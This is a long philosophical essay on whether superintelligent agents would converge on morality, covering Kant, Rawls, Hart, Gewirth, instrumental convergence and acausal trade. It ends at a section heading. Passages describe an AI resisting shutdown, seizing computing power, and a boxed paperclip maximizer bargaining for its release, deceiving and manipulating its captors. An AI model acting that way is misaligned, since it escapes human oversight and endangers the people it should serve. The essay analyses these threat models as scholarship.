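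Kant contrasts moral commands with practical advice, which matters only to someone who wants a certain result. He remarks that a doctor's instructions for curing a patient and a poisoner's for killing one are "of equal worth" in that each serves its purpose perfectly. A moral command, which he calls a categorical imperative, applies whatever one's purpose is. Kant reasons that it therefore can't concern the "matter of the action" or the action's results, only its form. The command is to act only on principles that one could at the same time will as laws for everyone.

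### The false promise

Kant calls the principle on which someone acts a maxim. One of his examples is a man who needs money and thinks of borrowing it on a promise he can't keep. We can set out Kant's test in four steps.

1. State the maxim. Here it is to borrow money when in need and promise to repay it, knowing that this will never happen.
2. Imagine the maxim as a law of nature, so that everyone in need of money makes such promises.
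3. Check whether such a law could exist without contradiction.
4. If it could, check whether a rational being could will it.

The man's maxim fails at the third step. If everyone in need made false promises, lenders would laugh at such promises as "vain pretense", and nobody could borrow money by promising to repay it. The man's plan therefore works only because other people's promises are usually honest.

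Kant applies the fourth step to a man who would rather enjoy himself than develop his talents, and to a prosperous man who refuses to help anyone in trouble. He grants that a world of idle or unhelpful people could exist, but thinks no rational being could will it. The idle man, as a rational being, must want his abilities developed because they are useful for "all kinds of possible aims". The prosperous man can't will a world without help because he may one day need it himself.

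None of this reasoning depends on anyone's goals. Lenders would laugh at the borrower whether he wanted the money for medicine or for poison, and they would laugh at a paperclip maximizer that tried to borrow steel on the same terms. Kant's argument for developing one's talents applies to both a doctor and a poisoner, since a talent for chemistry is useful to each.

### Hegel's objection

G. W. F. Hegel admired Kant for basing duty on the freedom of the will, but complained that the result was an "empty formalism". In *Philosophy of Right* (1821), he argues that a world without property contains no contradiction, and neither does a world without a particular nation or family, or one in which the whole human race has died. He writes that "a contradiction must be a contradiction of something", so theft and murder involve a contradiction only for people who already accept that property and human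 life should exist.

Suppose a man's maxim is to take whatever he finds useful. If everyone does this, nobody owns anything. Whether that is bad depends on whether property is worth having, and testing whether the maxim can be universal does not settle that. Hegel's remark about the human race applies to step 5 of the argument from convergence, which concerns the survival of human goods. If a universe without people involves no contradiction, consistency alone cannot give a superintelligence a reason to keep people in it.

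Hegel found the missing content in the family, the economy and the state, which he called ethical life. He held that an account of these institutions already contains the duties that the "empty principle" cannot supply. Parents, citizens and traders do have much more definite duties than rational beings in general. But a society of machines might have no families, and Hegel's method would then give its members different duties.

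In *Moral Law, Conscience and Reconciliation*, Ganzinger separates Hegel's charge of empty formalism from Hegel's other complaints, such as that Kant was too rigid about acting from duty alone. Ganzinger notes that philosophers still disagree about whether the charge is a serious obstacle for Kantians.

### Korsgaard's reply

Korsgaard (1985) gives the best-known answer to Hegel in *Kant's Formula of Universal Law*, where she distinguishes three things Kant could mean by a contradiction. On the logical reading, the action becomes impossible, because there can be no false promises where nobody accepts promises. On the teleological reading, the universal maxim conflicts with a natural purpose, such as that of promising, which is to create trust. On the practical reading, which she prefers, the action would no longer achieve what the agent wants from it.

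Hegel had raised his objection in an earlier essay, using Kant's example of a man who considers keeping money deposited with him. Hegel said that a system without deposits contains no contradiction. Korsgaard replies that nobody needs to assume that deposits are good, because the cheat himself relies on them. He wants the system to exist so that he can profit from it, but he would also be willing a law that destroys it. This is a contradiction because, for Kant, anyone who wills an end also wills the means it requires. The test therefore picks out actions that work only because most people don't do them, such as cheating in an entrance exam.

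Korsgaard's reading also answers F. H. Bradley's objection that the test is too strict. If everyone helped the poor, there would be no poor left to help, so the duty to help them would seem to contradict itself. But the helper wants to relieve poverty, and that aim is achieved if no poverty remains.

On this reading, the content comes from the agent's own purpose. Someone who steals a bicycle wants to keep it, and he could not keep it if everyone stole. But someone who steals to bring down the institution of property would get what he wanted if everyone stole. Hegel's objection still holds for such thieves, although they are rare.

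Violence is a harder case because killing, unlike promising, remains possible however often people do it. Korsgaard considers a man who plans to murder a rival for a job. If everyone got jobs this way, he would soon be a target himself, so he could not count on keeping the job. She draws on John Stuart Mill's idea that without security, no other good is worth much. Anyone who wants a thing normally also wants to be safe in possessing it, and universal violence would make that impossible. Korsgaard admits that this argument doesn't apply to someone who kills for revenge and does not care what happens afterwards. It also fails for an agent so well defended that other people's violence could not threaten what it had taken.

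Some scholars reject Korsgaard's reading. Stapleford (2007), in *On the Contradiction in Conception Test of the Categorical Imperative*, argues that the logical reading is more faithful to Kant's text. Wilson, in *Moral Health, Moral Prosperity, & Universalization in Kant’s Ethics*, holds that universal maxims must be consistent with "the integrity and effective exercise of rational agency". Similarly, Korsgaard suggests, in discussing the fourth step of Kant's test, that any will may need to be effective and free to take up new ends. It would be neither without developed talents and help from others. She offers this only as a sketch, but it gives a first list of goods that every agent needs.

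### Humanity as an end

Kant may not have needed such an empty principle. Parfit (2006), in *Kant's arguments for his formula of universal law*, says that Kant confused a principle that applies regardless of what anyone desires with one that restricts only the structure of people's maxims. A duty to relieve suffering, for instance, could apply to everyone whatever they wanted and still have a specific aim.

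Kant's second formula has an object of this kind, since it requires us to treat humanity, in ourselves and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. Allen Wood points out in a note to his translation of the *Groundwork* that Kant came to rely on this formula heavily. The universal law test mostly rules out particular maxims. When Kant later set out a full system of ethical duties, he connected only the duty of beneficence with that test and derived the other fifteen from the worth of humanity. Korsgaard agrees that the second formula easily handles the case of the vengeful killer.

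A superintelligence that accepted Kant's formula of humanity would protect people even if it had nothing to gain from them. That would do far more for human goods than a rule about promises. But by "humanity" Kant means roughly the capacity to set ends and reason about them. Respect for that capacity would leave people equally free to compose music or to stop.

A paperclip maximizer might have no reason to accept Kant's formula of humanity. Kant argues that each rational being necessarily regards its own existence as an end in itself, and must therefore regard every other rational being's existence in the same way. Most people probably do see themselves this way, but the maximizer regards itself as a means of making paperclips, and would melt itself down if that produced more of them. It claims no special worth for itself, so consistency does not require it to grant any to humans. A Kantian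 can answer that such a machine is clever but not rational, because a rational being could ask whether paperclips were worth making. The argument from convergence would then need the further premise that superintelligent agents will be rational in this richer sense.

### Helping agents with any objective

In his essays on morality as cooperation, Hutchins adapts Kant's test for agents that may have nothing in common. An agent begins by judging particular actions selfishly, generalises these judgements into rules, and then imagines each rule applying to everyone. If a rule would generally help other agents to pursue their objectives, it is good, and if it would generally hinder them, it is bad. (Hofstadter's superrationality, which Hutchins considers too brittle to be practical, is a relative of the same test.)

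Hutchins applies this to a doctor who kills a healthy patient to save five others with the patient's organs. If doctors could do this whenever it saved lives, people would be too frightened to seek treatment, so the rule would be bad. By the same reasoning, the owner of a robot repair shop should not dismantle a working robot for parts to mend five others. This would apply whether the robots composed symphonies or made paperclips after they left the shop.

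Hutchins leaves objectives out on practical grounds, because agents can see what others do but usually not what they ultimately want. He relies instead on benefits that serve most objectives, such as money, status and computing power. He also proposes testing moral codes in computer simulations. Researchers would give agents different objectives at the outset, have them follow a shared code, and keep the codes under which groups did best.

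Kant looks for a contradiction in one agent's will, whereas Hutchins weighs how much a rule helps agents against how much it hinders them. His results therefore depend on who is in the group. If nine agents want metal and one wants unspoiled mountains, a rule that lets anyone mine unowned land helps nine and hinders one. If the numbers were reversed, the same rule would be bad. Hutchins expects agents to bargain over such disagreements.

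The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replaces the individual's thought experiment with a real discussion. In *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1983), he holds that a norm is valid only if everyone affected could freely accept how everyone's following it would affect each person's interests. In the discussion, anyone may take part, challenge any claim and express any need, and nobody may use force. In a later essay on Hegel's criticisms of Kant, Habermas accepts that his principle is formal but denies that it is empty, because the participants bring real conflicts to the discussion.

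Habermas expects such discussions to settle questions of justice, and leaves most questions about the good life to individuals and communities. His participants are more flexible than Gauthier's bargainers because they may change how they understand their own needs as they talk. But the procedure does not favour any particular change. A council of agents who value only paperclips could hear everyone, revise a few opinions about what counts as a paperclip, and agree on fair quotas of wire without coming to value anything else.

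### Rawls's primary goods

If universal rules get their content from what agents want, a defender of convergence can look for things that all agents want. Kant notices that parents do something similar when they have their children taught many skills that might be useful, because they can't know what aims the children will have later. He adds that parents are often so anxious about this that they neglect to teach children which aims are worth having.

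The political philosopher John Rawls made such all-purpose means central to *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their talents, their social position or what they cared about. They could not choose without preferring some things to others, so Rawls assumed they would want more of what he called primary goods: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions of self-respect. A rational person wants these whatever else they want. Rawls called this a thin theory of the good because it assumes only as much about what is good as people need to choose principles of justice.

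Rawls saw that the theory rules out little. He described a man who can earn a living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. On Rawls's definition, counting grass is good for this man. Rawls thought that people generally enjoy using more complex abilities, and will prefer chess to draughts if they can play both, but he offered this as a fact about human psychology. His principles would protect the liberty and income of grass counters and cellists alike, and a society without cellists could be perfectly just.

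Thomas Nagel objected in his review *Rawls on Justice* (1973) that primary goods are not equally useful for every aim. Money and liberty suit people who want to follow private plans. They are less useful to someone who thinks a good life is possible only in a certain kind of community, or in a society that works together to develop higher human abilities. Rawls later explained primary goods as what citizens need if they regard one another as free and equal and want to cooperate on fair terms. This makes the list easier to defend in a democracy, but the list no longer follows from rationality alone. A machine that did not see itself as one citizen among equals would have no reason to accept it.

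### Hart's minimum content

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart tried to show that every society needs certain rules while assuming only one aim, survival. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), he argued that, given five simple facts about people, any society that is not a "suicide club" will need these rules. He called them the minimum content of natural law.

| Fact about people | What it supports | When the support weakens |
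|---|---|---|
| Anyone can be hurt or killed | Limits on violence | An agent can restore itself from backups |
| Nobody can dominate the rest alone for long, since even the strongest must sleep | Mutual restraint | One agent can overpower all the others together |
| People care about others only to a limited extent | Rules that curb selfishness | All agents share one aim |
| Resources are scarce and take work to produce | Property and promises | Agents need nothing that others can use |
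| People are often short-sighted or weak-willed | Organised punishment | Agents reliably keep any rule that benefits them |

Hart knew that the rules depended on the facts. In a 1958 article he imagined people who had shells like giant land crabs and could extract food from the air. For them, rules against violence and theft would lose the special status they have for us.

Machines might fit that description in part. An attack would threaten an AI system with backups less than it would a person, but the system could still lose its hardware and whatever it had learned since the last backup. It would probably want protection against sabotage, much as people want protection against murder, so the loss of bodily vulnerability might change the rule without abolishing it.

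Losing rough equality would weaken Hart's argument much more. Suppose an agent would gain 5 units of resources a year by raiding its neighbours and lose 20 to their raids. If everyone stops raiding, the agent is 15 units better off. If its defences are good enough that it would lose only 1 unit, a general ban leaves it 4 units worse off. The weaker agents still need the ban just as much, but they have little to offer in return. Several superintelligences of similar strength might therefore keep Hart's rules among themselves without extending them to people. Hart conceded that something like this had often happened in human societies, where masters restrained themselves towards one another but not towards their slaves.

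Lon Fuller raised a different objection in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He doubted that survival was what people chiefly cared about, citing Thomas Aquinas's remark that a captain whose highest aim was to preserve his ship would keep it in port forever. Fuller thought communication mattered more, because it gives people access to what others have thought and felt. Hart could reply that he had claimed to find only a minimum. But his rules would protect people equally well whatever they pursued, even if they sought nothing beyond survival.

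### Gewirth's argument from agency

In *Reason and Morality* (1978), the American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive rights from the mere fact that agents have purposes. His argument is roughly as follows.

1. An agent acts for some purpose, which it must regard as good.
2. It could not pursue any purpose without freedom and a degree of well-being, so it must regard these as necessary goods.
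3. It must therefore claim a right to freedom and well-being.
4. Its reason for claiming this right is simply that it is an agent with purposes.
5. It must therefore grant the same right to every other agent with purposes.

If Gewirth's argument works, a paperclip maximizer that attacks humans contradicts itself. This would be remarkable, because the argument doesn't require the maximizer to be vulnerable, sympathetic or anyone's equal. Gewirth also defined well-being broadly, to include life, health, not being lied to and access to education.

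In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Bernard Williams attacked the third step. An agent that needs freedom will want others not to interfere, but it need not think that interfering would wrong it. A chess player tries to avoid checkmate without claiming a right not to be checkmated. Similarly, the maximizer can defend its power supply while accepting that humans have excellent reasons to cut it off. Its position is consistent because it claims only a reason to fight and grants humans the same.

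Gewirth's followers have replied to this objection at length, most thoroughly Deryck Beyleveld in *The Dialectical Necessity of Morality* (1991), but few philosophers accept Gewirth's argument. Even if it is sound, it gives agents a right only to what they need to act. A pianist who gave up the piano to count blades of grass would keep the same rights, because she would still have purposes.

### The same goods as a source of conflict

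AI safety researchers reached a very similar list by a different route. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an advanced AI system with almost any goal will have reason to protect itself, acquire resources, use them efficiently and keep its goals from changing, unless its designers take care to prevent this. One of his examples is a robot built only to play chess. It has reason to resist being switched off, because it can't win games while it is off, and to break into other machines, because it can play better with more computing power.

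The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this idea as the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and *Superintelligence* (2014). He claims only that certain means are useful across a wide range of goals and situations. Exceptions include an agent that wants to be switched off, or one with a small task that it can finish quickly.

Resources and self-preservation closely resemble Rawls's wealth and Hart's survival, but Omohundro and Bostrom treat the shared need for them as a danger. Two agents that both need iron may agree on a rule about who owns which mine, or one may take both mines. Which happens depends on things such as how strong each agent is and how often they will meet, not just on their shared need for iron. Hutchins relies on universally useful goods to show why agents would cooperate, but agents can also fight over those goods.

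### What the shared goods leave out

Where the arguments from shared needs succeed, they support a few protections: safety from attack, liberty to pursue one's aims, enough honesty for promises and contracts to work, and some form of property. People with all of these would be far better off than people at the mercy of a hostile machine.

Most human goods aren't on the list, and the rest are there only to the extent that they are useful. Almost any agent needs some knowledge, such as how metals behave, but hardly any needs to know how a dead language sounded. Kant mentions love in his argument about the prosperous man, who may one day need "the love and sympathetic participation of others", but the argument depends on the man's need for help. An agent that could buy all the help it needed, or repair itself, would have no such reason to value love. Beauty, play and conscious enjoyment may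 be useful to creatures like us, but no one in this debate has shown that an arbitrary agent needs them.

Even the agreement on useful goods may not last. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* points out that people with very different worldviews now agree on the value of health, wealth and autonomy largely because these help with almost everything. Some philosophers think well-being is pleasure, and others think it is getting what one prefers. Both groups normally want people to be healthy, although neither thinks health is good in itself. With much better technology, the first group might design lives of uniform bliss with hardly any preferences, which the second group would regard as a failure. Each group might come to think the other's changes were making things worse.

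MacAskill and Moorhouse give two further reasons for doubt. People who state or act on unusual moral views today risk disapproval and lost opportunities to cooperate, so some of the agreement reflects pressure to conform. For example, the Mormon Church long endorsed polygamy, but in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, its president announced a revelation against it, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. People have also done little moral reflection so far, and their views could move much further apart as they do more, just as two people who set out from the same spot are still close after ten metres but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

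The comparison with walking assumes that reflection takes people in different directions, at least partly at random. It will not persuade anyone who expects good arguments to lead everyone towards the same conclusions, since more reflection would then bring people closer together. The point about health requires only that people value health as a means to different ends and become much better at pursuing those ends directly.

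Liberty could lose support in a similar way. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that liberal and egalitarian values may have spread partly because industrial societies that held them did better economically. If so, that advantage could disappear if machines did all the work and human labour lost its economic value.

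## Cooperation by shared reasoning, without contact or enforcement

An agent that nobody can threaten and that gains nothing from trade has little reason to keep Hart's rules or honour a bargain. It may still have a reason to cooperate if other agents think as it does, because it can then infer something about their choices from its own. Some decision theorists believe that this reasoning can lead strangers to cooperate even if they meet only once or never meet.

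### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, describes a prisoner's dilemma that he mailed to twenty friends in 1983. Each friend replied with C (cooperate) or D (defect), and that reply counted as their move against each of the other nineteen. Two cooperators earned $3 each, and two defectors earned $1 each. When a defector met a cooperator, the defector got $5 and the cooperator got nothing. The friends could not confer, and the game had only one round, so nobody could reward or punish anyone later.

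If all twenty sent a C, each would get $57, and if all sent a D, each would get $19. But whatever the others did, each player would earn more by sending a D. Hofstadter thought they should send a C anyway, and compared the problem to dividing 507 by 13. Two schoolchildren in different counties will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Similarly, if reasoning alone settles which letter to send, all rational players will send the same one, and each prefers $57 to $19. A player who reasons towards a D should expect the others to do the same, and so can't profit from their cooperation.

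Hofstadter calls players superrational if they reason this way and count on one another to do the same. Superrational players share a method but may still act differently. In another of Hofstadter's puzzles, a trillionaire offers a billion dollars to whichever of twenty people sends him a telegram, provided that exactly one does. If all of them send one, or none does, nobody wins. The superrational solution is for each person to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if a particular number comes up, which gives each a chance of winning of just under 2 per cent.

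To Hofstadter's disappointment, fourteen of his friends defected and earned $43 each, while six cooperated and earned $15 each. One defector explained that his choice wouldn't affect anybody else's. Some cooperated for reasons other than superrational ones, such as not wanting to appear in a magazine as a defector, and one had tossed a coin. So the experiment gives little sign that people reason superrationally, though Hofstadter later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were.

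Even players who accept the argument may not act on it if they doubt one another. In a dilemma invented by Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who held back get nothing. Holding back yields more on average only if the chance that all nineteen others hold back is above 10 per cent. If they decide independently, each must be about 89 per cent likely to hold back. A player who suspects that others are worrying about this has a reason to push, and will realise that the others have the same reason. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and thinks that very clever players may succumb to it sooner than slow ones. If so, cooperation may not increase steadily with intelligence.

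Hofstadter told his friends to aim only for as much money as possible, but his argument works for any other prize. Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, uses a similar game in which each of twenty players can add either 2 units to each other player's winnings or 5 to their own. Each player gets 38 if all cooperate and 5 if all defect. He then supposes the players are sadists and their winnings are hours in which they may torture a slave. The case for cooperating is just as strong, but cooperation raises the total from 100 hours of torture to 760. Oesterheld remarks that the moral choice would be to defect.

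### How logical decision theory reaches cooperation

Decision theorists disagree about whether Hofstadter's argument is sound because they disagree about what an agent should hold fixed when it imagines acting differently. In the formulas below, E[U | X] is the agent's expected utility given X, and "do" means the agent imagines setting something and works out what would follow.

- Causal decision theorists maximise E[U | do(action = a)].
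- Evidential decision theorists maximise E[U | action = a].
- Functional decision theorists maximise E[U | do(output of my decision procedure = a)].

Suppose an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. Its action has no causal effect on the copy's, so a causal decision theorist defects. An evidential decision theorist cooperates, because one copy's cooperation is strong evidence that the other cooperates too. A functional decision theorist also cooperates, because both copies run the same decision procedure and a different output would change both actions. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, is the best-known logical decision theory. In all logical decision theories, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure wherever anyone runs or predicts that procedure.

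The other agent doesn't have to be a copy. In Yudkowsky's one-shot dilemma over lives and paperclips, suppose the maximizer predicts what the humans will do and then does the same. Let p be the probability that its prediction is correct, whichever choice the humans make. The humans expect to save 2p billion people by cooperating and p + 3(1 − p) = 3 − 2p billion by defecting. Cooperation is better if

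2p > 3 − 2p, or p > 3/4.

A weak resemblance between the two sides is therefore not enough. More generally, cooperation of this kind needs four conditions:

- Each agent's choice depends on a prediction of the other's, or both choices come from the same reasoning.
- This connection is reliable enough for the payoffs.
- Each agent has good grounds for believing that the connection exists.
- Each can give the other something it wants, at a cost that leaves both better off.

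Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023), in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, point out that software might often face copies of itself, which people hardly ever do. AI systems might also predict one another by reading each other's code. In their example, two charitable funds must each spend $10,000 on either fighting climate change or cleaning the streets of their own town. Each fund values a dollar spent on the climate at 2 units, whichever fund spends it, and a dollar spent on its own town's streets at 3. If both clean their streets, each gets 30,000 units. If both pay for climate work, each gets 40,000. But whatever the other does, each gets 10,000 more by cleaning its own streets.

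If AI systems manage the funds, each can run a program that cooperates only when the other fund's program is identical. Neither side then gains by switching programs, but even a trivial difference in the code would end the cooperation. A more robust program cooperates outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise simulates its opponent and copies the result. When two such programs meet, each simulates the other simulating it, until eventually one cooperates outright and both therefore cooperate. With the payoffs from Yudkowsky's dilemma, an opponent that always defects against this program averages 0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.02, about half of what it would get by cooperating.

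The programs would work equally well for two militias that could either fight a common enemy or each terrorise its own district. Conitzer and Oesterheld also caution that the designers do the reasoning in these results, by choosing suitable programs. Researchers know much less about how to build an agent that learns to cooperate this way by itself.

### Soares on paperclips and nice things

In 2022 Soares argued that people who know a little logical decision theory tend to think its followers are friendly. He was responding to a suggestion that a paperclip maximizer might leave humanity a few stars or galaxies on game-theoretic grounds. Soares agreed that the maximizer would cooperate with a similar agent in a one-shot dilemma, but only because it would get more paperclips that way.

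Soares illustrates this with a variation on Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory. In the original, a predictor called Omega puts a million dollars in a closed box only if it predicts that the agent will take that box alone and leave a second box containing $1,000. Logical decision theorists take one box, which is the better choice if Omega is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time. In his parable, Omega's little sister Omicron puts the money in both boxes without predicting anything. The logical decision theorist now takes both, and an onlooker protests that such agents are supposed to take only one. They do so only when leaving the second box makes the million more likely.

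For the same reason, a logical decision theorist would normally defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it. Soares allows an exception if the agent mostly expects to meet others who punish those who exploit rocks. He fears that humans will be in the rock's position. If humans release a powerful AI without being able to tell what it will do, its later generosity can't have influenced their decision.

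Suppose people have locked up a paperclip maximizer, and it offers them half the universe in return for its release. They inspect it, judge that it is 50 per cent likely to keep its word, and accept, since an expected quarter of the universe is better than they hope to get from the next AI. A maximizer that planned to cheat would have looked the same to them and also been released. Keeping the promise therefore gains the maximizer nothing, and breaking it doubles the number of paperclips it can make. To give it a reason to keep its word, people would have to release it only if it really would do so, which would require understanding its mind in detail. Soares thinks anyone who understood an AI that well could probably build one that shared human values, and would not need to bargain. He also expects a superintelligence to manipulate the people holding it long before they understood it that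 well.

Even an honest maximizer would need to know what to make with the humans' half of the universe. Soares uses diamonds to stand for everything people care about, and argues that even "diamonds" is too vague until someone connects the word to the concepts the AI plans with. One commenter replied that the AI could promise to find out later what humans value. That seems reasonable if people can check that the promise is sincere, but they would still be supplying the content of the deal.

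Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, raised a more serious objection. He said that Soares mostly argues about whether people would get half the universe, when the interesting claim is that a misaligned AI might spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on satisfying existing people. By Soares's own estimate of the size of the reachable universe, a trillionth of it would contain about a trillion star systems. Some people expect this generosity because they think AI systems may be slightly kind, which is a separate debate. Others think someone might give the AI something in return.

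The likeliest buyers are humans in other branches of history. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, history constantly splits, and people may succeed in building an AI that shares their values in some branches but not in others. Suppose the successful humans agree to spend a fraction r of their resources on paperclips, provided that the maximizer leaves a fraction f of its resources to humans in the branches where it wins. If humans succeed in a share m of the branches, and the maximizer values every paperclip equally, it gains from this deal when

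m r > (1 − m) f.

If humans succeed in one branch in a thousand and offer 1 per cent of what they have, they can trade for about a hundred-thousandth of the universe in each other branch. But Soares suspects that the outcome is already nearly settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses, the same offer would secure only about a quarter of one star system. He adds that the humans making the offer would not know whether the AI that killed their counterparts wanted paperclips or giant gold obelisks, so they would have to divide it among many possibilities. The disagreement is therefore partly over m, which nobody knows how to estimate.

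Soares also grants that compassionate aliens might one day buy recordings of human minds from a paperclip maximizer. Both hopes depend on buyers who already care about people. If richer buyers wanted gold obelisks, the maximizer would make obelisks instead.

Another commenter suggested that an AI might choose its policy as though it didn't yet know what it would value, like Rawls's choosers behind the veil of ignorance. It would then give human values some weight in case they turned out to be its own. This would give the maximizer a reason to help people even if it got nothing in return. But it's hard to see why an agent that knows it wants paperclips would reason this way. And the weight it gave to music would depend on how likely it thought it had been to end up loving music.

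### A compromise across the multiverse

Oesterheld thinks superrationality matters little on Earth, where people usually have better evidence about one another than their own choices provide. It matters much more if the universe is vast or one of many, because there are then probably many agents who think about such problems the way we do. These agents can't affect one another, but they may care about what happens far away.

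He imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where little suffering remains. She can reduce it a little more, which is worth 1 unit to her, or create a happy society that makes art and studies science, which is worth 100 units to agents elsewhere with different values. In a distant region, an art lover has nearly all the art she could want and could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If the two think alike, each can treat her own decision to help as evidence that the other will help too. If both help, both gain, even though neither will ever learn that the other exists.

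Oesterheld argues that, to get the most from this cooperation, each agent should maximise the same weighted sum of all the agents' utility functions. The sum has the form that Harsanyi derived, but here it sets the terms of a trade. Agents who favoured their own values would miss some of the gains. Suppose two agents can each either keep 10 units or give the other 11. If each weights its own utility even a fifth more heavily than the other's, both keep their 10 when each could have had 11. Oesterheld recommends weights that give every participant the same expected gain, though he admits that "the same gain" needs a more exact definition. He rejects scaling all utility functions from 0 to 1 and counting them equally, because a millionaire who made such a deal with a beggar would spend half his fortune on the beggar's aims and receive little in return.

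An agent can accept all of this and still not know what to do, because the sum can't be calculated until someone specifies the utility functions. Oesterheld holds that agents with almost any values can reason this way, as in the case of the sadists, if they meet a few conditions. An agent must care about the consequences of actions, including those in distant places. Others must be able to work out what it wants and provide some of it, and everyone must gain from the exchange. He treats the participants' actual values as an empirical question and considers several kinds of evidence.

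| Evidence | What it suggests | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of how people judge future societies | People back a policy if they expect it to make later generations more caring and moral | Caring may stand in for other goods, such as welfare, and distant civilisations may be different |
| A survey of professional philosophers | Their answers to Newcomb's problem are almost unrelated to their other views | It reveals hardly anything about values |
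| Surveys of the LessWrong forum, where most members accept non-causal reasoning | Members are mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals | They are a small and unusual group |
| Biological and cultural evolution | Many species may come to care about others who can return favours | It is easy to invent reasons why human values should be universal |

Oesterheld says that studying human superrationalists gives "only … very weak evidence" about what the compromise should contain. He is fairly confident, for example, that aliens care less than humans about the Bible or the United States. He also expects the compromise to favour concerns that many participants share, such as justice, welfare and freedom. Peculiar local attachments would count for less, since few participants support each one and some have as many opponents as supporters.

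Small mistakes about values could do serious harm. Yudkowsky has warned that an AI with almost every human value except a dislike of boredom might spend eternity repeating a single perfect experience. Oesterheld thinks human values are less fragile than this, and that a future of repetitive happiness would still be far better than one full of suffering. He adds that if an agent is trying to help many distant civilisations with similar values, an attempt that misses one civilisation's values will probably satisfy another's.

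This mechanism is more promising for the argument from convergence than most. If evolved species commonly value art, friendship and discovery, a paperclip maximizer that joined the compromise would have a reason to produce them, even after killing everyone on Earth who wanted them. But it would produce them wherever that took the fewest resources, and perhaps in forms suited to other species. Oesterheld also acknowledges that most superrational agents might be artificial. If so, and if their makers usually failed to give them the intended goals, the compromise could include very little that humans would recognise as good.

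### Critch and respect for boundaries

The mathematician and AI researcher Andrew Critch expects shared reasoning to favour more definite norms. His *acausal normalcy* (2023) discusses acausal trade, in which agents with no contact bargain by modelling one another. He thinks people worry too much about deals between two particular agents and should think more about what would count as normal behaviour among a great many. He believes that doing so slightly strengthens the case for familiar values such as nonviolence, honesty, diversity, charity and mercy.

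Critch gives special importance to respect for boundaries. He defines a boundary as an approximate causal separation between two regions of physical or abstract space, such as a cell membrane, a garden fence, a computer firewall or a national border. Minds with nothing else in common could probably recognise many of these, so strangers could plausibly agree on a rule to respect them. If machines respected people's boundaries and left them enough space and resources, people could go on making music even if no machine thought it worthwhile.

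But the rule protects a fenced rose garden and a fenced car park equally. Applying it also requires judging which boundaries matter. A cancer cell has a membrane, and a surgeon has to cut through both the patient's skin and the tumour. We approve of the operation because we value the patient's life, and causal separation alone gives us no reason to. Honesty and nonviolence are also rules of conduct. Charity and mercy require some concern for others, but whether charity means giving books or paperclips depends on who receives it. Diversity comes closest to something worth having for its own sake, but even a collection of paperclips can be diverse.

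Respect for boundaries might not extend to people. One sceptic in the discussion argues that human boundaries hold mainly because people fight back when others cross them, and that this threat would deter an AI much less. A reader of *acausal normalcy* compares humanity to explorers entering a jungle, whose inhabitants may have settled norms among themselves but can still eat the explorers. Another reader suggests that the group of cooperators consists of everyone who honestly tries to work out the norms and keep them. Critch doesn't think that acausal norms solve the problem of keeping humanity safe from AI.

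### Bostrom's cosmic host

*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) goes further and suggests that we may owe deference to norms we don't yet know. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean whatever beings have the preferences and agreements that prevail at the largest scale. They might be galactic civilisations, superintelligences, a god, or the operators of a simulation we live in. He thinks such a host probably exists, because there are several independent ways it could. Cosmic norms could arise if its members came to share values as they matured, or if they coordinated by meeting or by modelling one another's choices.

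We would have a prudential reason to respect these norms if the host could affect things we care about. Bostrom also describes three possible moral reasons:

- The norms, or an idealised version of them, might be part of what morality is.
- Ordinary duties of courtesy and cooperation might apply, as they do to a guest in someone's house.
- If there are objective moral truths, beings far wiser than us would probably know more of them.

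He concludes that we have reason to make any superintelligence we build a good cosmic citizen, one that is modest, lawful and helpful to the other members. He warns that caring only about the welfare of humans and other life on Earth might be objectionable. He leaves open what the norms require, including how much each member's preferences count. Influence might be allocated per person, per civilisation or per joule of energy.

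Prudence and courtesy support only rules of conduct. In one of Bostrom's examples, the other passengers in a railway sleeping compartment all want the window open. A stronger passenger who wants it shut may have a moral reason to leave it open, but needn't conclude that a cold draught is good. The other two reasons could help us learn what is worth having. If wiser beings had found that love or knowledge was valuable, we should take that seriously. But this assumes that they investigated the question and judged it well, and nobody knows what they concluded. By the same reasoning, we should give up human goods if the host thought them worthless.

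The host might even prefer that we fail to give an AI human values. Bostrom considers the possibility that civilisations which lose control of their AI systems usually end up with systems that share the same goals. If the host consisted mostly of such systems, it might welcome another one and be disappointed if we succeeded. If failures instead produced many different AIs that competed for resources, the host might prefer us to succeed.

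He thinks it plausible that the host cares less about what goals a new AI has than about how cooperative it is, which depends partly on how easily it can get enough of what it wants. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred, so an AI that shared their values could be easy to satisfy. Cosmic norms might also allow each member to use some of its resources however it likes. A paperclip maximizer could then fill its galaxy with paperclips and still be a good cosmic citizen, just as an AI acting for humans could fill its own with concerts and universities.

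## Who counts as a party, and what happens to everyone else's values

Bostrom's cosmic citizens may do as they like with their own galaxies, but only if others respect their claim to them. Every arrangement described so far has a similar condition. A party's preferences count because the others gain from its consent, and this protects both the party and the things it loves. The argument from convergence therefore works only if people are included as parties when much stronger agents cooperate. Philosophers have long asked what the strong owe to those who can offer them nothing.

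### Hume's weaker creatures

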